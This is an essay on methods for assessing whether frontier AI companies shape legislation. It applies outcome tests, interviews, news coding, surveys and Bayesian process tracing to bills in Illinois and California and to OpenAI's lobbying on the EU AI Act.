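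A simple outcome test gives no clear answer. The two developers that backed the bill will have to pay to comply with it, which counts against the idea that they backed it for their own gain. But the cost may be trivial for them and heavier for a mid-sized rival. They may also gain from having similar rules in several states. OpenAI described this benefit openly, and it doesn't depend on keeping competitors out. Lawmakers estimate that Illinois, California and New York make up roughly 40% of the US AI market.

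The test can be more informative when applied to single provisions. Carrigan and Coglianese note that a grandfather clause, which exempts existing firms from a new requirement, raises entrants' relative costs. SB 315's audit rule does nearly the reverse, since existing large developers must comply from 1 January 2028, while a company that qualifies later gets 90 days to do so. The wording doesn't look like an attempt to protect incumbents.

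That could change as computing gets cheaper. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If the computing threshold stays fixed, the revenue threshold will increasingly determine which companies need an audit.

### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

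The early text of SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let California's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems. Certification would have been voluntary and open to developers of any size, and it would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. Fathom, an AI policy non-profit, campaigned for the bill.

The bill closely resembles Dean Ball's plan in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Ball proposes that governments authorise several competing private bodies to certify frontier developers. Developers that opt in would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. Ball was a fellow at Fathom and thanks three of its staff in the paper, so his ideas had an obvious possible route into the bill.

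Ball's work may not have shaped SB 813. McNerney introduced the bill in February 2025, and Ball's paper cites remarks from March, so the published version can't have been the bill's original source. An earlier draft might have been, or Fathom might have given both men the same idea. Even if Ball's work did shape the bill, that would be evidence of Fathom's influence, not any developer's.

A voluntary scheme can still favour large companies. Suppose certification costs $5 million a year and the protection it gives from lawsuits is worth 0.1% of annual revenue. A developer with $50 billion in revenue would get protection worth $50 million, while one with $500 million would get only $500,000 and would do better to stay out. Certification would be worthwhile only for developers with revenue above $5 billion. The smaller developer could still operate, but it would compete with a larger one that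 carries less legal risk.

The 2025 text of AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required anyone conducting an AI audit under state law to enrol with a state agency first and meet standards of conduct. Auditors would have paid the direct costs, but could have passed them on to the developers that hired them.

AB 1405's rules for auditors are closer to the occupational licensing Stigler described than anything in SB 315 is. Established audit firms might welcome a requirement that kept out small competitors, and a shortage of auditors would raise prices for developers. But developers choose and pay their own auditors, so the public also has reason to want auditors' independence checked. An analyst applying the outcome test to AB 1405 should therefore record audit firms' positions as well as AI companies'.

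### Why the test is weak for frontier AI

Stigler could compare dozens of states and occupations, but a safety law for frontier AI may cover every similar company, leaving no comparison group. The companies it might harm most are ones that never start, so they don't appear in any data.

The cost of computing already keeps most companies out of frontier AI development. A $5 million audit adds 5% to a training bill of $100 million, the threshold in California's SB 1047, and 0.5% to a bill of $1 billion. These shares would be smaller if the bill included staff and failed experiments. If no companies enter the market after an audit requirement takes effect, the cost of computing is a more likely reason than the audit.

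It would also take years to notice a fall in entry. Suppose one new company reaches the frontier every two years on average, at random intervals. The chance of seeing no entrant for *T* years is then e^(−T/2), which drops below 5% only after about six years. By then the technology, the prices and probably the law would have changed.

Even a sound safety rule may favour incumbents. If a law requires strong protection against the theft of model weights, a company that already has a large security team will find it easier to comply. The rule would have the same effect on competition whether an incumbent or an independent expert had asked for it. It is more useful to ask whether a cheaper rule would have given the same protection, and whether any developer argued for the more expensive one.

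### Whether large firms want barriers

A broader objection to looking for entry barriers is that large technology companies have seldom sought rules against their rivals and have more often fought regulation. Carpenter describes a similar pattern in other industries. The drug companies that stood to gain most from US laws of 1938 and 1962 fought them "tooth and nail", and large firms opposed environmental rules that they could bear more easily than small firms could.

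Much of the record in AI supports the objection. Technology companies opposed New York's RAISE Act, Meta refused to sign the EU code, and the super PAC Leading the Future supports lighter regulation. OpenAI also backed an earlier Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophic harm, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. The company later called its blanket support an oversight and said it had never supported the shield. The shield would have weakened the rules without keeping any company out of the market.

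But Altman did ask for licensing in 2023, and two of the largest developers endorsed SB 315. The objection is a reason to look for weakened duties first, but not to rule out entry barriers. Researchers can check for an attempt to create a barrier by looking at what changes the supporters asked legislators to make. A developer that wanted to burden start-ups would have asked Illinois to lower the $500 million threshold or extend audits to companies below it, while one that wanted to burden only mid-sized rivals would have had reason to leave the threshold alone and oppose fees based on revenue.

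## Interviews, press reports and documents as evidence of cause

A researcher can investigate why a legislator changed a clause by interviewing participants, collecting press reports, or reading documents the participants wrote at the time. Interviews and press reports are easier to gather, but they mostly show which kinds of influence people notice. Documents can link a specific change to a specific firm, if the researcher can get them.

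### What 17 experts reported

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They found the experts through membership lists, web searches and personal referrals, so the sample isn't random. One interview was with a current congressional staffer, one was with a former staffer, and the rest were with people at universities, research organisations, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They didn't approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

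The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (steering which problems and remedies officials consider) | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture, for example by funding research | 10 |
| Information management, such as withholding facts about a model | 9 |
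| Status (deference to executives and engineers) | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Information overload | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 |

These figures show how many interviews a channel came up in, not how much it changed any rule. The experts might also have given a different list if they hadn't had the table in front of them.

Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, and one of the three, an economist, said that regulatory barriers to entry don't matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". The former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that only its rivals have to spend more.

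Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Together they named 14 goals for regulation, so they would have struggled to agree on the public interest that Carpenter's test requires.

Interviews like these are most useful as leads. Two experts separately brought up Cédric O, a former senior French official who joined the developer Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the EU AI Act that would have helped the company. Both may have read the same news story, so the second mention adds little evidence, but a researcher can now look up the person, the company and the provision.

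### What 100 news articles contain

Birhane and colleagues drew up a list of 27 "capture mechanisms" in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement (such as the revolving door), market influence, elusion of law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They then read 100 news articles and found 249 instances of these mechanisms.

The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from a collection they had assembled and took the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three global AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act. An online summary by Birhane and colleagues describes all 100 as coming from around those events, but only the Reuters articles were chosen on that basis.

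The results depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles in the researchers' own collection and 3% of the Reuters articles, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5% respectively. In Wei and colleagues' interviews, by contrast, advocacy was the second most common channel. Reuters may have had little to report about private meetings, so the 3% is not a reliable measure of how much lobbying took place.

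The coding also required a lot of judgement, and another pair of coders might well have arrived at a different total from 249. Two researchers read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and agreed on none for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any mechanism they could not agree on.

Many of the instances do not involve influence over a rule. One of the most common codes was disregard for existing laws, but a company that breaks a privacy law hasn't changed it. Another mechanism is hype about what a technology can do, which may or may not affect what legislators decide.

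Birhane and colleagues state that their study does not seek to quantify the extent of capture and can't show whether the mechanisms affected regulation. Even so, they urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. Their list of mechanisms can help researchers decide what to look for, but a count of news reports can't support the conclusion that capture is an emergency.

Official transcripts avoid some problems of news coverage because they contain everything the witnesses said. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at six Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 to identify the dominant ideas about AI. A transcript shows who first raised an idea at a hearing, but not who may have suggested it to a senator beforehand.

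### Asking insiders who had influence

A reputational survey asks people close to a decision to name or score the groups that influenced it. Dür calls the result "attributed influence". Researchers can ask a group about its own influence or that of other groups, or they can ask outside experts. The method is fairly simple, and the answers can cover every channel of influence at once, including those that leave no written record.

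However, such a survey measures a company's reputation for influence. Dür warns that experts may generalise from a few prominent cases or repeat the common belief that big companies are powerful. In AI, a chief executive who speaks at summits will come to mind more easily than a policy manager who spent months on one definition, so the survey will overrate visible companies relative to quiet ones.

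Respondents may also have reasons to mislead. A trade association can exaggerate its influence to impress its members, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. When Dür and a colleague surveyed groups involved in European trade policy, non-governmental organisations and business lobbyists each complained about the other's power. Yackee's survey on FDA rules found a similar bias.

A survey can partly correct for a firm's fame by including a provision on which the firm took no position. If 20 officials rate OpenAI's influence at an average of 8 out of 10 on a provision it lobbied over, and 7 on one it never mentioned, most of the 8 reflects its reputation. Asking respondents exactly what the firm changed and how they know also helps.

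Dür describes the EAR instrument, in which the researcher asks each actor about its own influence, asks the other main actors about that actor's influence, and then checks the answers against an independent investigation of the case. Five developers would give five self-assessments and 20 ratings of one another, which are easy to collect. But all 25 answers would come from companies with a stake in the result, so the independent investigation matters most.

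### Process tracing step by step

Process tracing can serve as that investigation. It has five steps:

1. State the claim narrowly, for example "the committee deleted clause 8 because firm A asked it to".
2. List the rival explanations. Another company or a government may have asked for the same thing, the committee may have had reasons of its own, or an outside event may have changed its mind.
3. Write down what each explanation predicts before opening the files. If firm A caused the deletion, its request should come before the first draft without the clause, and the person who deleted it should have known about the request.
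4. Gather drafts, emails, calendars and interviews, and put them in order of date.
5. Weigh each find by how likely it would be under each explanation.

People most often go wrong in judging whether the same evidence would exist if the firm had made no difference. An email in which firm A asks for a clause to be deleted is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because a firm that disliked the clause would probably have sent it anyway. A drafter's note reading "deleted at A's request" is much stronger evidence, because it would be hard to explain if A had made no difference.

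Bayes' rule turns this reasoning into numbers. Let *p* be the probability of the claim before the find, *a* the probability of the find if the claim is true, and *b* its probability if the claim is false. The new probability is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose a researcher starts with a probability of 0.3 that the firm caused the change. She then finds evidence that had a 0.6 chance of turning up if the firm caused the change and a 0.1 chance if it didn't. The firm would be responsible in 30 of 100 such cases. The evidence would turn up in 18 of those 30 and in 7 of the other 70, so the probability that the firm caused the change rises to 18/25, or 0.72.

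All three inputs are guesses, and the answer depends heavily on them. The table keeps *a* at 0.6 and changes the other two.

| Starting probability | *b* = 0.05 | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

The same document can therefore leave the claim anywhere from unlikely to nearly certain. A table like this one is more useful than a single figure because readers can use their own starting point. Estimating *b* deserves the most work because it requires thinking through how each rival explanation could have produced the same evidence.

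Past cases can help set the starting probability. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest Group Success in the European Union*, argue that business is less successful overall than citizen groups in EU policymaking, although it can protect its interests when there is little conflict. Their result is a reason not to start by assuming that a company got its way on a contested European law, although success is not the same as influence.

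Researchers can multiply the effects of several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent under each explanation. A newspaper report based on the same email adds no further evidence, and counting both at full weight would wrongly raise the probability in the example from 0.72 to 0.94.

Failing to find evidence also matters, but only if the search would probably have uncovered it. If the researcher in the example had looked and found nothing, the probability would have fallen from 0.3 to 0.16. But if poor records had left only a 15% chance of finding the evidence even when the firm was responsible, the probability would have fallen only to 0.29. Dür cautions that researchers who apply process tracing too strictly may treat a gap in the records as proof that nothing happened. He therefore expects process tracing to underestimate influence. He expects preference attainment scores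 to overestimate it, so he suggests using the two methods together.

### OpenAI's white paper on the AI Act

The drafting of the EU AI Act shows how much a researcher can learn from good documents. Perrigo's TIME article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) used records that the magazine had obtained from the European Commission through freedom-of-information requests. They include a seven-page white paper that OpenAI sent to Commission and Council officials in September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT.

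Three OpenAI employees had met Commission officials in June 2022. According to the official record, they were worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems, which can do many tasks, as "high-risk", a label that brings strict duties on transparency and human oversight. A Commission source told Perrigo that OpenAI had not explained at the meeting what good regulation would look like. The company later said it wrote to officials in September at policymakers' request.

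OpenAI's white paper made four main requests. The last column below shows what Perrigo reported about the text the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023.

| Draft rule in 2022 | OpenAI's request | Parliament's text in June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose providers could avoid high-risk duties by ruling out high-risk uses, but not if they had reason to expect misuse | Exempt providers that rule out those uses, assess misuse periodically and take reasonable steps against it | No wording that suggested general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk, but some new duties for "foundation models" |
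| Systems were high-risk if they wrote text that could pass as human | Drop this and rely on the Act's rules on labelling AI content | Dropped |
| A "substantial modification" required a new assessment | Exempt changes that improve safety | Not reported |
| Many uses in education and hiring were high-risk | Cover only uses that materially affect a person's opportunities | An exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions |

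Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for". On the second request, that is correct as a statement about agreement. Whether OpenAI caused the change is harder to say, because several others wanted much the same:

- Microsoft and Google had argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to high-risk uses, not on those that build general-purpose systems.
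- Ten trade associations signed BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*, a response to the French proposal of May 2022 to bring general-purpose AI within the Act.
- In October 2022 the US government sent its own comments, the U.S. government's *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022). A passage in Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) warns that risk-management duties for all general-purpose providers would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible".

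ChatGPT's popularity may also have changed legislators' minds. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, write that it surprised EU legislators in 2023. That could explain why Parliament created a separate category for foundation models, with or without the white paper. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported the new category.

The documents also don't show that OpenAI's paper reached Parliament. OpenAI sent it to the Commission and the Council, but the clause about text that could pass as human came from a draft report in Parliament, and Parliament dropped it. To show influence, a researcher would need evidence that Parliament's negotiators saw the paper or heard its arguments from someone who had. The negotiators could also have noticed for themselves that the clause overlapped with the labelling rules, which was OpenAI's main objection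 to it.

Bayes' rule shows how little the request proves by itself. The claim that OpenAI's paper caused Parliament to drop the clause again starts with a probability of 0.3. If the claim is true, OpenAI must have made the request, so *a* is 1. But a company facing strict new duties would quite likely have objected anyway, so *b* might be 0.7, and the probability rises only to 0.38. If a records request then turned up an email in which a parliamentary negotiator gave OpenAI's paper as the reason for the deletion, the probability would rise from 0.38 to 0.92, assuming a 40% chance of finding such an email if the claim were true and a 2% chance otherwise.

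The exemption for assistive systems looks like the most promising change to trace. OpenAI supplied replacement wording, and Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that the exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". Researchers would first need to check whether the idea was already in the Council's July 2022 drafts, which the white paper cites. If it was, OpenAI may have been supporting someone else's amendment.

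Influence is also harder to attribute when several companies ask for the same change. If any one of the requests from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google would have been enough, removing just one would have made no difference. None of the three would then have had influence on its own, even though together they did. A researcher should therefore also test the claim for the group as a whole.

Documents may not record influence that a company has without making a request. In May 2023 Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the EU AI Act, and later said the company had no plans to leave. Legislators who feared losing a service might have softened the text without hearing from OpenAI again. Process tracing would detect this only if someone had written the fear down or would admit to it in an interview.

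### Getting the records

The white paper became public because TIME requested it. EU law gives people a right to request documents from the Commission, the Council and Parliament, with exceptions for commercial interests and some internal discussions. In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies but not Congress, so researchers can use it to get a developer's emails to the Commerce Department but not to a senator. States have their own public records laws, and some have separate rules for their legislatures.

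A narrow request for documents usually works better than a broad one. The researcher can name the provision, the dates and the officials, and ask for attachments, calendar entries and drafts with comments. If a company wrote to two institutions, asking both can help, since one may release a passage that the other blacks out. The researcher should also keep a list of refusals so that readers can judge how much is missing.

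The date stamped on a document can be later than the date it was sent. A copy of OpenAI's white paper has a Commission register stamp of 11 May 2023, about eight months after the company sent it. The stamp may come from the handling of a records request. A reader who mistook the stamp for the paper's date would place OpenAI's lobbying after the release of ChatGPT instead of before it.

Records often become public too late to affect the decision. TIME published its article six days after Parliament voted, although negotiations with the Council were still to come.

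Lawsuits can uncover documents that records requests can't. In the United States, each side can require the other to hand over relevant internal documents through a process called discovery. Lawsuits against tobacco companies made millions of internal documents public, including many about how the companies dealt with regulators and scientists. In AI, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made some of the company's early emails public, but that dispute concerns OpenAI's founding and structure, not its lobbying. The parties choose documents to win their case, and judges can keep commercially sensitive ones secret. A lawsuit that challenges a regulation may produce even less, because the court usually reviews the agency's record, not the companies' files.

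Leaks and anonymous sources fill some of the gaps. Perrigo's account of what officials took away from the June 2022 meeting comes from one unnamed Commission source, though the official record supports part of it. Someone who leaks a document may hold back a reply that would change its meaning. Interviews can also mislead. Dür notes that lobbyists tend to claim credit and officials tend to deny that anyone swayed them, and that both forget what happened or make it sound neater than it was. A good way to check an interviewee's account is to ask for an email or diary entry that supports it.

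### One case in a sector of five firms

Process tracing suits frontier AI because a single drafter's note can be strong evidence about one firm's influence. The sector is also small enough that a researcher can put the public statements of all five developers on one timeline and check whether a rival asked for the same thing first.

Because there are so few companies, only a few officials may have dealt with a given developer on a given clause, so an anonymous source is easy to identify. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that most credible leaders on AI policy either have ties to industry or would take a job there after government. People who hope to work for a developer have a reason not to talk about that company.

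Case studies are also hard to generalise from. Dür points out that researchers tend to study the most contested decisions and often don't explain why they chose them. In AI, the well-documented cases are likely to be those where a journalist or campaign group already suspected influence, so a collection of them would exaggerate how often developers succeed. It would rarely include quiet technical changes, where Dür and colleagues would expect business to do better.

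A fairer approach is to list a law's provisions, pick several at random before looking at any records, and publish every result, including inconclusive ones. The estimate would still be rough. If a researcher traced five provisions and found a developer's influence in three, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all provisions the developer influenced would run from about 15% to 95%, assuming the five are independent.
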